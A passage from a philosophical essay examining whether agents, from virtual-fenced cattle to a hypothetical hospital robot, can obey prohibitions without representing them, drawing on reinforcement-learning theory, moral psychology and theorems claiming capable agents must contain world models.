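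Ward describes a similar standard for states that carry information. Many philosophers hold that a state represents a bagel only if it can occur when the bagel is partly hidden, in different light or absent. A robot that reacts only when a red cross appears in its camera image would fail this standard too. A robot that can work out, while still in the laundry, which route avoids the cabinet would do much better.

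### Fences without posts

Virtual fencing for farm animals is a real case. Each animal wears a collar that takes the place of posts and wire. The collar finds the animal's position by satellite and compares it with a line whose coordinates the farmer has sent. When the animal reaches the line, the collar sounds a tone, then gives an electric shock unless the animal stops or turns round.

Campbell, Lea and colleagues (2017), in *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?*, tested such collars on eleven heifers in a six-hectare paddock in Australia. The line at first confined the herd to 40 per cent of the paddock. After about two days, all the heifers mostly stayed behind it. Then five collars malfunctioned, and the heifers wearing them regularly crossed the line while the other six stayed behind it. The researchers removed those five heifers and continued with the rest. They moved the line twice, opening 60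 and then 80 per cent of the paddock, and finally ran it lengthways down the middle.

In these later periods, the six heifers spent on average at least 96.7 per cent of their time in the permitted area, which still allows about 48 minutes a day outside it. Campbell and colleagues counted the crossings for each animal and found an average of nearly eight a day. Some of these may be errors, since the recorded positions could be about 5 metres out. But the heifers could hardly have avoided crossing altogether, because nothing warned them that they were getting close to the line. The tone began only when a heifer was on the line and lasted 2.5 seconds, so an animal walking at a metre a second would be 2.5 metres past it by the time the tone ended.

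After each move, the first heifer to reach the new line took an average of four and a quarter hours. After the first two moves, she had to cross the old line to get there. More than 80 per cent of the signals in these periods were tones without a shock, so the heifers usually responded to the warning.

Sheep did much the same. In *Controlling Within-Field Sheep Movement Using Virtual Fencing*, Marini, Llewellyn and colleagues (2018) kept six sheep out of one end of a small paddock for three days. Three people watched from a viewing platform and triggered tones and shocks from the sheep's collars by remote control. Thirty minutes after the researchers removed the virtual fence, the sheep crossed its former position.

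*Temporary Exclusion of Cattle from a Riparian Zone Using Virtual Fencing Technology* (Campbell, Haynes and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial on a commercial farm in which a virtual fence kept ten heifers away from a river for about ten days. Four of them once spent about half an hour on the forbidden side during the trial. Their collars had apparently gone into standby, a safety feature that stops the signals for a while after a certain number of shocks. When the researchers switched the fence off at the end, all ten heifers crossed the line within about two hours.

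These groups were small, but larger trials also found that the collars work. Campbell, Lea and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing for Cattle Behavior and Welfare*, kept 32 steers behind virtual fences and 32 behind visible electric tape for about four weeks. Both kinds of fence held the animals most of the time, and on average 71.5 per cent of the collars' signals were tones alone. If a steer behind a virtual fence lost its collar, the researchers replaced the collar the same day, in case the steer drew the others across the line.

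In *Behavioral Adaptations of Nursing Brangus Cows to Virtual Fencing*, Nyamuryekung'e, Cox and colleagues (2023) worked with 28 cows in a pen with three feeding stations, one of them in the part that the fence closed off. They switched the fence off for three days and on for three, then repeated the cycle. The cows spent 98 per cent of their time in the permitted part when the fence was on, compared with 70.7 per cent when it was off. (The paper also puts them in the forbidden part for 12 per cent of the time with the fence on, apparently a misprint for 2, the only figure that fits its other averages.)

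In 66 per cent of the daily records with the fence on, the cow received no signal because she never went near the line. That share rose from 59 per cent in the first cycle to 74 per cent in the second. On those days the cows were like the robot whose errands never take it to the cabinet. They may have learned to avoid that end of the pen, or they may have found enough hay elsewhere.

### What the animals tracked

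The heifers in the 2017 trial turned back at a boundary, and when it moved, they turned back in the new place. They seem to have been responding to their collars rather than representing where the line was, though an observer who couldn't hear the tones might conclude otherwise. The five with faulty collars mostly stayed behind the line until their collars failed, then crossed it. The others crossed the old line about four hours after it moved. The delay may show some lingering wariness of the place, or they may just have had no reason to go there sooner.

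The simplest explanation is that the heifers were responding to the tone. The tone is a proxy cue that accompanies the boundary only because the collar compares the heifer's position with a stored line. The collar therefore represented the boundary, as the people on the platform did in the sheep trial.

This undermines the discrimination argument where it seemed strongest. If her collar isn't working, a heifer may be in the same inner state on both sides of the line. When it is working, the tone changes her inner state, and this change controls what she does. If the change represents anything, it represents the tone or the shock that may follow. A defender could treat the heifer and her collar as a single system, which does contain a representation of the line. But then the conclusion is no longer about the heifer, whose behaviour we set out to explain, and a flat battery can remove the representation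 without changing anything in her.

Some of the animals turned back without receiving a tone or a shock. When the heifers by the river first reached the line, only three received a tone. One walked on and received a shock, and Campbell and colleagues saw her reaction make the whole group retreat.

Cattle can learn to avoid the place itself if nothing else warns them. Marini and colleagues describe an earlier study by Markus and others in which collars kept cattle from a trough by giving shocks without a tone. The cattle could recognize the place only by its look and position, and they were unwilling to cross where the fence had been after it was gone. Campbell and colleagues (2017) report that cattle in the same study that had trained with a visible electric fence avoided the area less after that fence was gone.

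The heifers from the 2017 trial may have learned a place too. In an earlier experiment, the collars kept them from some hay in a small paddock, and they eventually refused to go much further than the gate. Campbell and colleagues think the heifers may have learned where the line was, although they may instead have come to associate the hay with shocks.

An animal that has learned which place to avoid comes closer to what the discrimination argument claims, and it should stay away even if its collar fails. But it will also stay off good grass after the farmer moves the line. The animals that followed the tone soon used the new pasture, but only a working collar kept them out of the old exclusion zone.

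The collars in the 2017 trial also gave no signals to an animal moving faster than a certain speed, so a heifer could avoid a shock either by turning back or by running across the line. In the earlier experiment with hay, one of the six had consistently run forward. She did better in the larger paddock, where she may have found it easier to turn away, but she could still have avoided a shock by running across.

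A hospital could keep a robot away from its medicine cabinet in a similar way. A separate guard program would store the cabinet's position and send a stop signal whenever the robot's arm came too close. The builders would train the robot to obey the signal. The robot wouldn't need to represent the rule, the boundary's location or the consequences of crossing it. It could still avoid the cabinet very reliably, as long as the guard program had the right position, kept working and detected every way of reaching the cabinet.

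The builders would also have to test the guard and the robot together. They could switch the guard off under supervision to see how much the robot's good record depended on it. Faulty collars accidentally provided the same test for the heifers. The builders could also reverse the signal. With a virtual fence, silence means the animal may proceed, so an animal whose collar fails is free to cross. The guard could instead send a steady all-clear signal while the arm was away from the cabinet. If the builders trained the robot to move its arm only while receiving that signal, the arm would stay still whenever the guard went silent.

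## Refusing an act without representing its consequences

A heifer may stop at her collar's tone because she expects a shock if she walks on, or only because earlier shocks have made her averse to walking on when she hears it. In the second case, she refuses an act without representing its consequences. Research on learning explains how an agent can do this, and some psychologists think people obey certain moral prohibitions in much the same way.

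### Storing a value or predicting an outcome

An agent under model-free control stores a value for each act in each situation. Rewards raise the value, punishments lower it, and the agent chooses the act with the highest value. An agent under model-based control predicts the outcome of each act, using an inner model of how the world responds, and chooses the act with the best predicted outcome.

A simple rule for updating a stored value, Q, is:

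Q becomes Q + a(r – Q)

Here r is the latest reward, which is negative for a punishment, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far Q moves towards r. Suppose the ward robot's value for opening the medicine cabinet starts at 0, a is 0.5, and the builders give the robot a reward of –10 each time it opens the cabinet.

| Punishment | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.5(–10 – 0) | –5 |
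| 2 | –5 + 0.5(–10 + 5) | –7.5 |
| 3 | –7.5 + 0.5(–10 + 7.5) | –8.75 |

Rolling past the door has a value of 0, so the robot now rolls past. It has to tell this door from the others, though a proxy cue such as a red cross is enough. But the number –8.75 contains no information about drugs or patients, since punishments for scratching the paint could have produced the same number.

Suppose the pharmacist moves the drugs to another floor and the builders stop the punishments. Opening the cabinet is now harmless, but its value stays at –8.75, because the value changes only when the robot opens the door, which it no longer does. A model-based robot that learned of the move would predict no harm and could start using the cabinet the same day.

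Like the robot with ten separate inhibitions, this one has nothing to stop it from drilling into a full cabinet. Drilling could spill the same drugs, but the value of drilling starts at 0. A model-based robot that could predict the spill would refuse to drill the first time.

Many artificial agents use a network to estimate an act's value from its features instead of storing a separate value for each act, so a new act that resembles a punished one may start with a value below 0. An agent punished for opening the door might also be somewhat averse to prying it open with a screwdriver. It might have no aversion to ramming the cabinet with a trolley, even though that could do the same damage, because ramming looks nothing like opening a door.

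### Testing for habits

Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of control with a test called outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by using a drug to make them ill after they eat pellets. They then return the rats to the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new from pressing it. A rat that presses because it expects a pellet should now press less. Rats with moderate training did press less, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. Researchers call this inflexible behaviour a habit.

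Researchers test whether avoidance is a habit by removing the threat and seeing if the avoidance continues. De Wit's group tried five times to produce inflexible habits in people through long practice, twice with avoidance, and failed each time.

In one attempt, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a white square warned of an electric shock to one wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that this wrist was safe, and showed the signals again. Responses to the signal for the safe wrist fell by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Longer practice did not make the students significantly less selective. An experiment with unpleasant noises gave a similar result, even though some participants practised 96 times with each signal over two days. The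 other three attempts used rewards, and two of them repeated the procedure of the only study published by then that had found this effect of longer practice in people.

People may need far more practice than this to form an inflexible habit. But everyone in the two avoidance experiments could still say what each signal had predicted, so practice had evidently not replaced their knowledge of the consequences.

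In the experiments, flexibility is a sign of good control, but it can weaken a prohibition. The students stopped trying to avoid the shock to one wrist because the researchers told them, truthfully, that the wrist was safe. If a robot avoids the medicine cabinet only because it predicts that someone will be poisoned, a visitor could get it to open the door by convincing it that the cabinet holds just bandages. This would not work on a robot that relies on a stored value of –8.75, because that robot does not predict what will happen if it opens the door.

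More recent work has found some habitual avoidance in people. In *Costly habitual avoidance is reduced by concurrent goal-directed approach*, Glück, Zwosta and colleagues trained people extensively to avoid something unpleasant by responding to colours that filled the screen. After removing the threat, they paid participants for correct responses to pictures that appeared on top of the same colours. Participants made more mistakes when the response that paid conflicted with their old avoidance response. In another experiment, the researchers explained in advance which responses would pay, and the extra mistakes disappeared, though participants were still slower. The habit had survived, but a clear competing goal could override it. A hospital that relied on such a habit would be at risk, because a nurse's request for bandages could override it in the same way.

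Habits may also come from repetition alone. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that the more often people made a choice in training, the stronger their habit of making it became, whatever its value. They also found no evidence that different laboratory tests of habit measure the same thing. They argue against equating habit with model-free control, which depends entirely on past reward and punishment. If the robot also learned by repetition, each uneventful round would strengthen its tendency to roll past the cabinet. But that would be a habit of following its usual route, which might not help on an unusual errand.

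### Moral prohibitions as stored aversions

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that model-free control explains some moral prohibitions. His main example was the trolley problem. Most people think it permissible to flip a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it will kill one. But most think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one and save five. Ayars (2016) sets out Cushman's explanation in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* Model-based control favours saving the five in both cases. But pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so model-free control gives it a negative stored value, whereas flipping a switch has no such history.

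Few people have ever killed anyone, so the aversion to killing can't come only from personal experience. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) makes a similar proposal and suggests that people also acquire stored values by watching others or by mentally simulating an act and its results. Someone who acquired the aversion through simulation would have represented the consequences then, but wouldn't need to do so when she later refused the act.

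If people have such aversions, they should feel them even when they know that an act is harmless. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked some participants to perform five pretend attacks:

- hitting a man's shin with a hammer, when the "shin" was a plastic pipe inside a fake trouser leg
- smashing a rubber hand with a rock
- firing a replica handgun in the man's face
- drawing a rubber knife across his throat
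- smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table

Other participants watched someone else do these things, or did harmless things that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how strongly the participants' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance increases under some kinds of stress. In the minute before the action, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform an attack, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something harmless. If the stress had come only from imagining an injury, watching should have been as stressful as performing. The researchers concluded that people are averse to the acts themselves.

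That reading seems reasonable, though performing an attack also makes a person responsible for it, and some participants may have worried about hurting the man by accident. The aversion was also not very strong. Only one participant refused every action, so most people could apparently overcome it when they believed an act was harmless.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate aversion to acts from aversion to outcomes with two sets of questions. One asked about acts without their usual harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play. The other asked about witnessing harm, such as seeing a football player break a leg. Ayars reports that people more averse to the acts were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, but aversion to the outcomes did not predict such condemnation. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for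 You*, argue that people condemn others' harmful acts partly because they would be averse to doing the same things themselves.

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, analysed the choices of 36 people who repeatedly chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own coloured zone, but about 30 per cent of the time it led to the other picture's zone. In whichever zone they reached, participants made another choice, which led to a shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some rounds and for a stranger in others, and the researchers actually delivered a tenth of them at the end.

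Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone and picture B to the yellow zone. This time A unexpectedly leads to yellow, where the participant gets a shock. Under model-free control, she avoids A next time because choosing it ended badly. Under model-based control, she chooses A again because B is more likely to lead to yellow.

People used both methods. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 for shocks to themselves and 0.45 for shocks to a stranger. This suggests that people rely somewhat more on stored values when learning to avoid harming others. But the difference is modest, and in this example the model-free choice makes a return to the yellow zone more likely.

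### Ayars's objections

Ayars doubts that aversion is enough to make an act seem wrong. She imagines Sam, who witnesses an armed robbery at his favourite coffee shop. He may dread coffee shops afterwards, but he won't think it immoral to visit one. The participants who smacked a doll against a table presumably didn't think they had done anything wrong either. Ayars suggests that people condemn an act only if they also recognize that it breaks a moral rule, and that an aversion may add force to the rule. A rule could also explain the questionnaire results, since people who firmly accept "do not harm" may both dislike pretend stabbings and condemn pushing the man.

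Ayars acknowledges that Cushman could accept a role for rules and still hold that stored aversions matter. Cushman's account would then be much less simple. The objection matters less for the robot, which only has to leave the cabinet shut and doesn't have to think that opening it is wrong. But if Ayars is right, we can learn little from human morality about how well aversions work alone, because people usually have a rule as well.

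Ayars also argues that if moral judgements come from stored values, they should vary with people's experience. Boys generally use and see more physical force than girls, so on this view they should learn a stronger aversion to pushing. But a study of 8,778 people found that men were slightly more willing than women to accept sacrifices like the one on the footbridge. She adds that people from different cultures give much the same answers, and that even three-year-olds condemn pushing the man.

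Ayars considers the reply that a small amount of experience is enough and that nearly every child gets it. The update rule shows how this could work. If a is 0.5, three punishments of –10 bring the value to –8.75 and ten bring it to –9.99, so a child punished ten times would be only slightly more averse than a child punished three times. But if a were much smaller, the difference would be large, and nobody knows which figure is right for pushing. As Ayars observes, this reply needs evidence that so little experience is enough.

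Ayars's remaining objection concerns intention. People usually judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end, as in the footbridge case, than when it is a side effect, as when someone diverts the trolley. Cushman suggested that pursuing the goal "harm a person" has led to bad results in the past, while pursuing the goal "divert a train" hasn't. Ayars points out that someone who diverts the trolley also knows that a person will die. Cushman therefore needs to show either that intended harm usually has worse results for the agent than foreseen harm, or that stored values attach only to what the agent intends. Ayars finds little support for either. A child who pulls a toy from the bottom of a pile, knowing that the rest will fall and break, will probably get into trouble even though the child didn't intend to break them.

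Ayars accepts that this objection applies less to Crockett's explanation. Crockett suggests that when people think through the results of an act, they tend to stop at the first bad outcome. If the death is a side effect, they can ignore it and still count the five lives saved, but if the death is the means, the rescue comes after it, so stopping at the death leaves out the rescue too. This may explain the difference in people's judgements, but it requires them to predict the death, so they are not refusing the act without representing its consequences.

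### Options that don't come to mind

An agent could also keep to a prohibition by never considering the forbidden act. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, found that people often treat immoral acts as impossible at first. In the experiments, which Phillips describes in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport. They then judged whether the person could take a taxi, hijack a passing car, sell the broken car in exchange for a ride or levitate. Participants called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40 per cent of the time when they had only 1.5 seconds to answer, but rarely when they had unlimited time. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated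 the finding for immoral acts.

The researchers in these experiments named the options, so the participants did not leave them out entirely. Participants had to read about hijacking a car before calling it impossible, and they presumably noticed some difference between that and taking a taxi, since they answered differently about the two. To find out whether people can leave an option out without recognizing it, researchers have to study what comes to mind when nobody suggests any options.

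*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* reports nine experiments by Morris, Phillips and colleagues. In one, they asked people what they would cook after dental surgery, when they had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants then listed every dish that had come to mind. About 66 per cent of these were dishes they liked more than average, but only 49 per cent were better than average for someone with the restrictions. Of the dishes they chose from this list, 85 per cent were better than average for the situation. The researchers conclude that stored values determine which options come to mind, and that people then use what they know about the situation to choose among them.

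On this account, an agent can leave out an option without recognizing it at the time. An option with a low stored value is less likely to come up, so the agent may never assess it. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019), a review of research, similarly concludes that people by default consider acts that are both likely and generally valuable. An agent that leaves out options this way may be unaware that there is anything to refuse, unlike McDowell's brave soldier, who clearly sees the danger that his friend's need silences.

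However, the evidence for this is better for mediocre options than for terrible ones. In other experiments, Morris and colleagues taught people to associate each month of the year with between 1 and 12 points, then asked them to choose a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task in which the points were irrelevant. High-value months came to mind more often, but so, to some extent, did the lowest-value months. When the months subtracted points instead of adding them, their values made no significant difference to which ones came to mind. If forbidden acts work like the lowest-value months, a strong aversion could make an act more likely to come to mind.

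Leaving an option out also gives no protection once someone suggests it. A nurse who asks for morphine raises the option of opening the cabinet. An agent that never considered forbidden acts also couldn't anticipate them in others. Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017) reports that Phillips and Cushman suggest people switch between two ways of thinking about what is possible. One leaves out immoral acts and guides people's own behaviour, while the other includes them so that people can foresee what others might do. Similarly, a robot that had to warn staff about thieves would need to represent opening the cabinet, even if it never considered doing so itself.

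### What stored aversions miss

A stored aversion works even if the robot can't predict consequences, and it can protect the robot from false claims about them. But it can weaken if the robot keeps learning. Suppose the staff empty the cabinet for cleaning and guide the robot's arm through opening it twice. Nothing bad happens, so r is 0 each time, and the value rises from –8.75 to about –4.4 and then to –2.2. If a request for bandages adds 3 in favour of opening, the robot would still refuse after the first opening but not after the second. When the drugs are back in the cabinet, the robot will open it on request, because the stored value doesn't record that the two openings were harmless only because the cabinet was empty. The builders could prevent this by fixing the values after training, but then the robot couldn't unlearn a mistaken aversion.

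Another problem is that some harmful acts don't resemble anything the agent has learned to avoid. Cushman and colleagues give the examples of signing an order for torture and pressing a button that releases a bomb. People know what these acts lead to, but the movements themselves may cause no aversion, because they have none of the features that usually go with a victim's distress. Similarly, a robot that has learned not to pull on the cabinet door may still send an electronic command that unlocks it, or ask a porter to open it.

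Cushman's answer to this problem is that stored values can also attach to broadly described acts such as "harm a person". Ayars points out that his account needs this to explain why people think it wrong to poison one person's drink to save five others. Few people have ever had a bad experience from putting something in a drink. An aversion to harming people could also cover the drill, the trolley and the electronic command. But the robot could apply it to drilling only if it could tell that drilling would harm someone, which would require representing the consequences.

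An aversion to doing anything to the medicine cabinet, like the shared mechanism that blocks every act on it, would cover the case of the drill without the robot having to predict harm. But it would not stop the robot from giving a patient a bottle of morphine that a nurse had left on a shelf.

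## Theorems that say capable agents must contain a model

To refuse to hand over that bottle, the robot would have to predict what a patient might do with it. Since 1970 several researchers have offered proofs that any agent good enough at its task must contain a model of its surroundings. If they are right, perhaps only agents that aren't very capable can keep to a boundary without representing anything about it. But the proofs define "model" differently, and some of the definitions are so weak that an object as simple as a doorstop meets them.

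### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, meaning anything that helps control how events in another system turn out. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird and the gun belong to the system, and the events in the hunter's brain are the regulator. The system and the regulator together determine whether the shot hits.

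They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become less predictable. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

An optimal regulator may respond in different ways to the same state of the system, but these responses must all lead to the same outcome, because otherwise the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring one of them. It can therefore keep just one response to each state and remain optimal. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model because the state of the system determines its response.

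This is much less than their title claims. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models even in this sense, and describe those as unnecessarily complex. This sense of "model" is also very weak, because a regulator can give the same response to every state. By this definition, a robot whose arm never moves is a model of the ward. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. It meets the definition, but the angle has nothing to do with the location of the hole.

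Their measure of success, the entropy of the outcome, is also odd. Thobani notes that a regulator can minimize it by forcing the same bad outcome every time. By this measure, a robot that opened the medicine cabinet on every pass would be an optimal regulator of the cabinet door.

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since cited it as evidence that brains or robots need internal models. The proof doesn't support this, because it doesn't require the regulator to predict anything.

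### The internal model principle

From the 1970s, control engineers developed more rigorous results, known as the internal model principle. The principle is usually stated as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the AI alignment website Alignment Forum, calls this a sentence "where every word needs a footnote". *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the central claim as being that a controller can counteract a class of disturbances only because it contains a model of whatever causes them.

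Thobani examines a general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham. It has a source of disturbances, a controller, and a "plant", which is the thing the controller keeps in a good state. It makes four assumptions:

- The state of the source determines the states of the controller and the plant.
- When regulation is perfect, the full sequence of the controller's states would reveal how the source started.
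- The system settles into a good state and stays there.
- While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

Therefore, each state of the source corresponds to a distinct state of the controller, so the controller's changes mirror those of the source. This excludes the golfer's fixed putter. But a reader commenting on *The Internal Model Principle* suggested that the theorem just assumes its conclusion. The reply was that this sounded about right, though Wonham and others claim that the assumptions naturally hold for real controllers that are doing their job.

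Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground under the front wheel is the source, the spring is the controller, and the frame is in a good state when the ground is level. Each ground height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's length corresponds to the ground's height, and the setup meets all four assumptions. But the spring doesn't use its length to predict anything, and its length can't change before the ground's height does, because the ground sets it at every moment.

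Thobani argues that the problem remains even if we require the controller to keep mirroring the source without further contact. His example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach for good, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which can serve as a clock. The rock's position and the time on this clock together determine the height of every later wave. We can therefore sort the rock's states into those that go with a high wave and those that go with a low one, and the sorted states will mirror the sea perfectly. But the rock does not use this correspondence, and unless the states in each group have something else in common, nobody could sort them without already knowing the waves.

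Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to succeed at something. Bechtel's standard for representations also required a user, but the valve in Watt's governor met it just by responding to the angle of the arms. The valve wouldn't meet Thobani's stricter standard, because it responds to the present speed and doesn't predict anything.

### Beliefs that an observer can assign

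Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. They prove that an observer can still interpret every successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

The observer first chooses a good set, which contains every acceptable combination of a state of the agent and a state of its environment. A system that is in the good set now may leave it later. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set as a group of combinations within the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. An agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

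Suppose a robot rolls back and forth between the medicine cabinet and the linen cupboard. If its camera detects a red cross when the robot arrives at a door, the robot enters a state called "hold" and keeps its arm still. If not, it enters "reach" and opens the door. The good set contains every combination in which the medicine cabinet is shut.

| Robot's state | Where it is | In the good set? | In the regulating set? |
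|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Medicine cabinet | Yes | Yes |
| Reach | Linen cupboard | Yes | Yes |
| Reach | Medicine cabinet | Yes, while the door is still shut | No, because the robot is about to open it |
| Hold | Linen cupboard | Yes | The observer can include it or leave it out |

The observer assigns a belief by looking up the robot's state in the regulating set and finding the places paired with it. If the set contains only the first two rows, a robot in "hold" believes it is at the medicine cabinet. When the observer also includes the last row, the same robot believes only that it is at one of the two doors.

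The theorem guarantees that the robot updates these beliefs consistently. After each act and camera reading, its new belief must allow every place where it might now be, given its old belief. This condition is equivalent to the system staying in the regulating set. Because the system never leaves that set, the robot's next place must be one that is paired with its next state, and so one that its next belief allows.

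The theorem therefore covers every system that stays in its good set, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The robot whose arm never moves is like the doorstop, while the one in the table is slightly more like the detective. Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible really exist in the system. But the model also depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use.

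This gives the discrimination argument a conclusion of sorts, but it applies to doorstops too. It also doesn't help the hospital predict anything, because the theorem derives the robot's beliefs from the assumption that it never opens the cabinet on this ward. If someone moves the cross to the linen cupboard, the robot will soon open the medicine cabinet. The theorem then no longer applies, because the robot is no longer a good regulator.

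### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out to prove something stronger. They count something as a world model only if it approximates the real probability that a given act in a given state leads to each possible next state. They reject Conant and Ashby's theorem as evidence for such a model, partly because the regulator could always give the same response.

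They make the following assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two acts to choose from and can always observe the present state.

The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate, d, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent on any goal up to that depth. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and d is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

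The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens 30 per cent of the time when the robot pushes it. The builders give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.

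| k | Chance that the door opens at most k times | Chance that it opens more than k times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 3. Three openings in ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3, which the builders got just by watching which button the robot pressed. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the worse button when the two chances are close, so it could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4. The estimate would then lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

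Goals with more pushes allow better estimates. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that:

error ≤ √[2P(1 – P) / ((n – 1)(1 – d))]

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because pressing the button counts as one step and each push counts as two, the push and its result. With 25 pushes the depth is 51, and for a perfect agent and a P of 0.5 the error is at most 0.1. A failure rate of 0.75 would double this bound to 0.2, but raising the depth to 201 would bring it back to 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information, provided that its failure rate is no higher than this on long enough goals.

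They also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five acts. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The average error still shrank at about the rate the formula predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Rare outcomes and immediate goals

The formula gives a much weaker guarantee for rare events. If P is 0.01, n is 51 and d is 0, the error can be as large as 0.02, which is twice the probability.

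An event with a probability of 1 per cent on each attempt has a 78 per cent chance of not happening in 25 attempts. A perfect robot would therefore press green even at k = 0, just as it would if the event were impossible. Its choices on these goals would differ between the two cases only with 69 or more attempts, which means a depth of at least 139. The robot would have to be perfect at goals of depth 793 to bring the formula's limit down to 0.005, half the true probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited depth or some failures need not learn every rare transition.

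Prohibitions often guard against such rare outcomes. Suppose opening the medicine cabinet led to a poisoning one time in a hundred. Even if a robot were very good at goals of depth 51, the theorem would not guarantee that it had any information about the danger.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't put limits on the probabilities when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose the robot only wants the door to be open after its next act. Pushing works 60 per cent of the time and pulling 30 per cent, so it should push. It should still push if the figures were 6 and 3 per cent. Its choice shows which act is better, but not how high or low either probability is. An agent has to take these probabilities into account only when its goals require several steps.

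The theorem also doesn't cover agents that can't take on new goals, such as a robot under model-free control with a single set of stored values. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, a post explaining a mathematical paper, considers agents that maximize one fixed reward, the usual case in AI research. In almost every environment, the best policy for such an agent contains only enough information to pick one act in each state. For a robot that can either open or pass each of 31 doors, that is 31 bits, one per door. Exact probabilities would take infinitely many bits. The post adds that this result is far from showing that the information inside the agent has the structure of a world model.

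### An agent that wanders at random

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their environment. If the agent may choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which button to press, but otherwise did everything right, would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough, where each goal is a choice between two sequences.

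Cifuentes points out that the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot without working sensors could wander at random, and since its goals have no deadline, it would eventually push the door as often as they required. It could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. Its only intelligent act would be to press the right button at the start, which requires the door's probability and some arithmetic.

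Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly. If the goals were about what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world at all. These seem to be serious limitations, because real tasks usually have deadlines, and a robot's builders can reward it only for results that they or its sensors can detect.

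### What a world model leaves out

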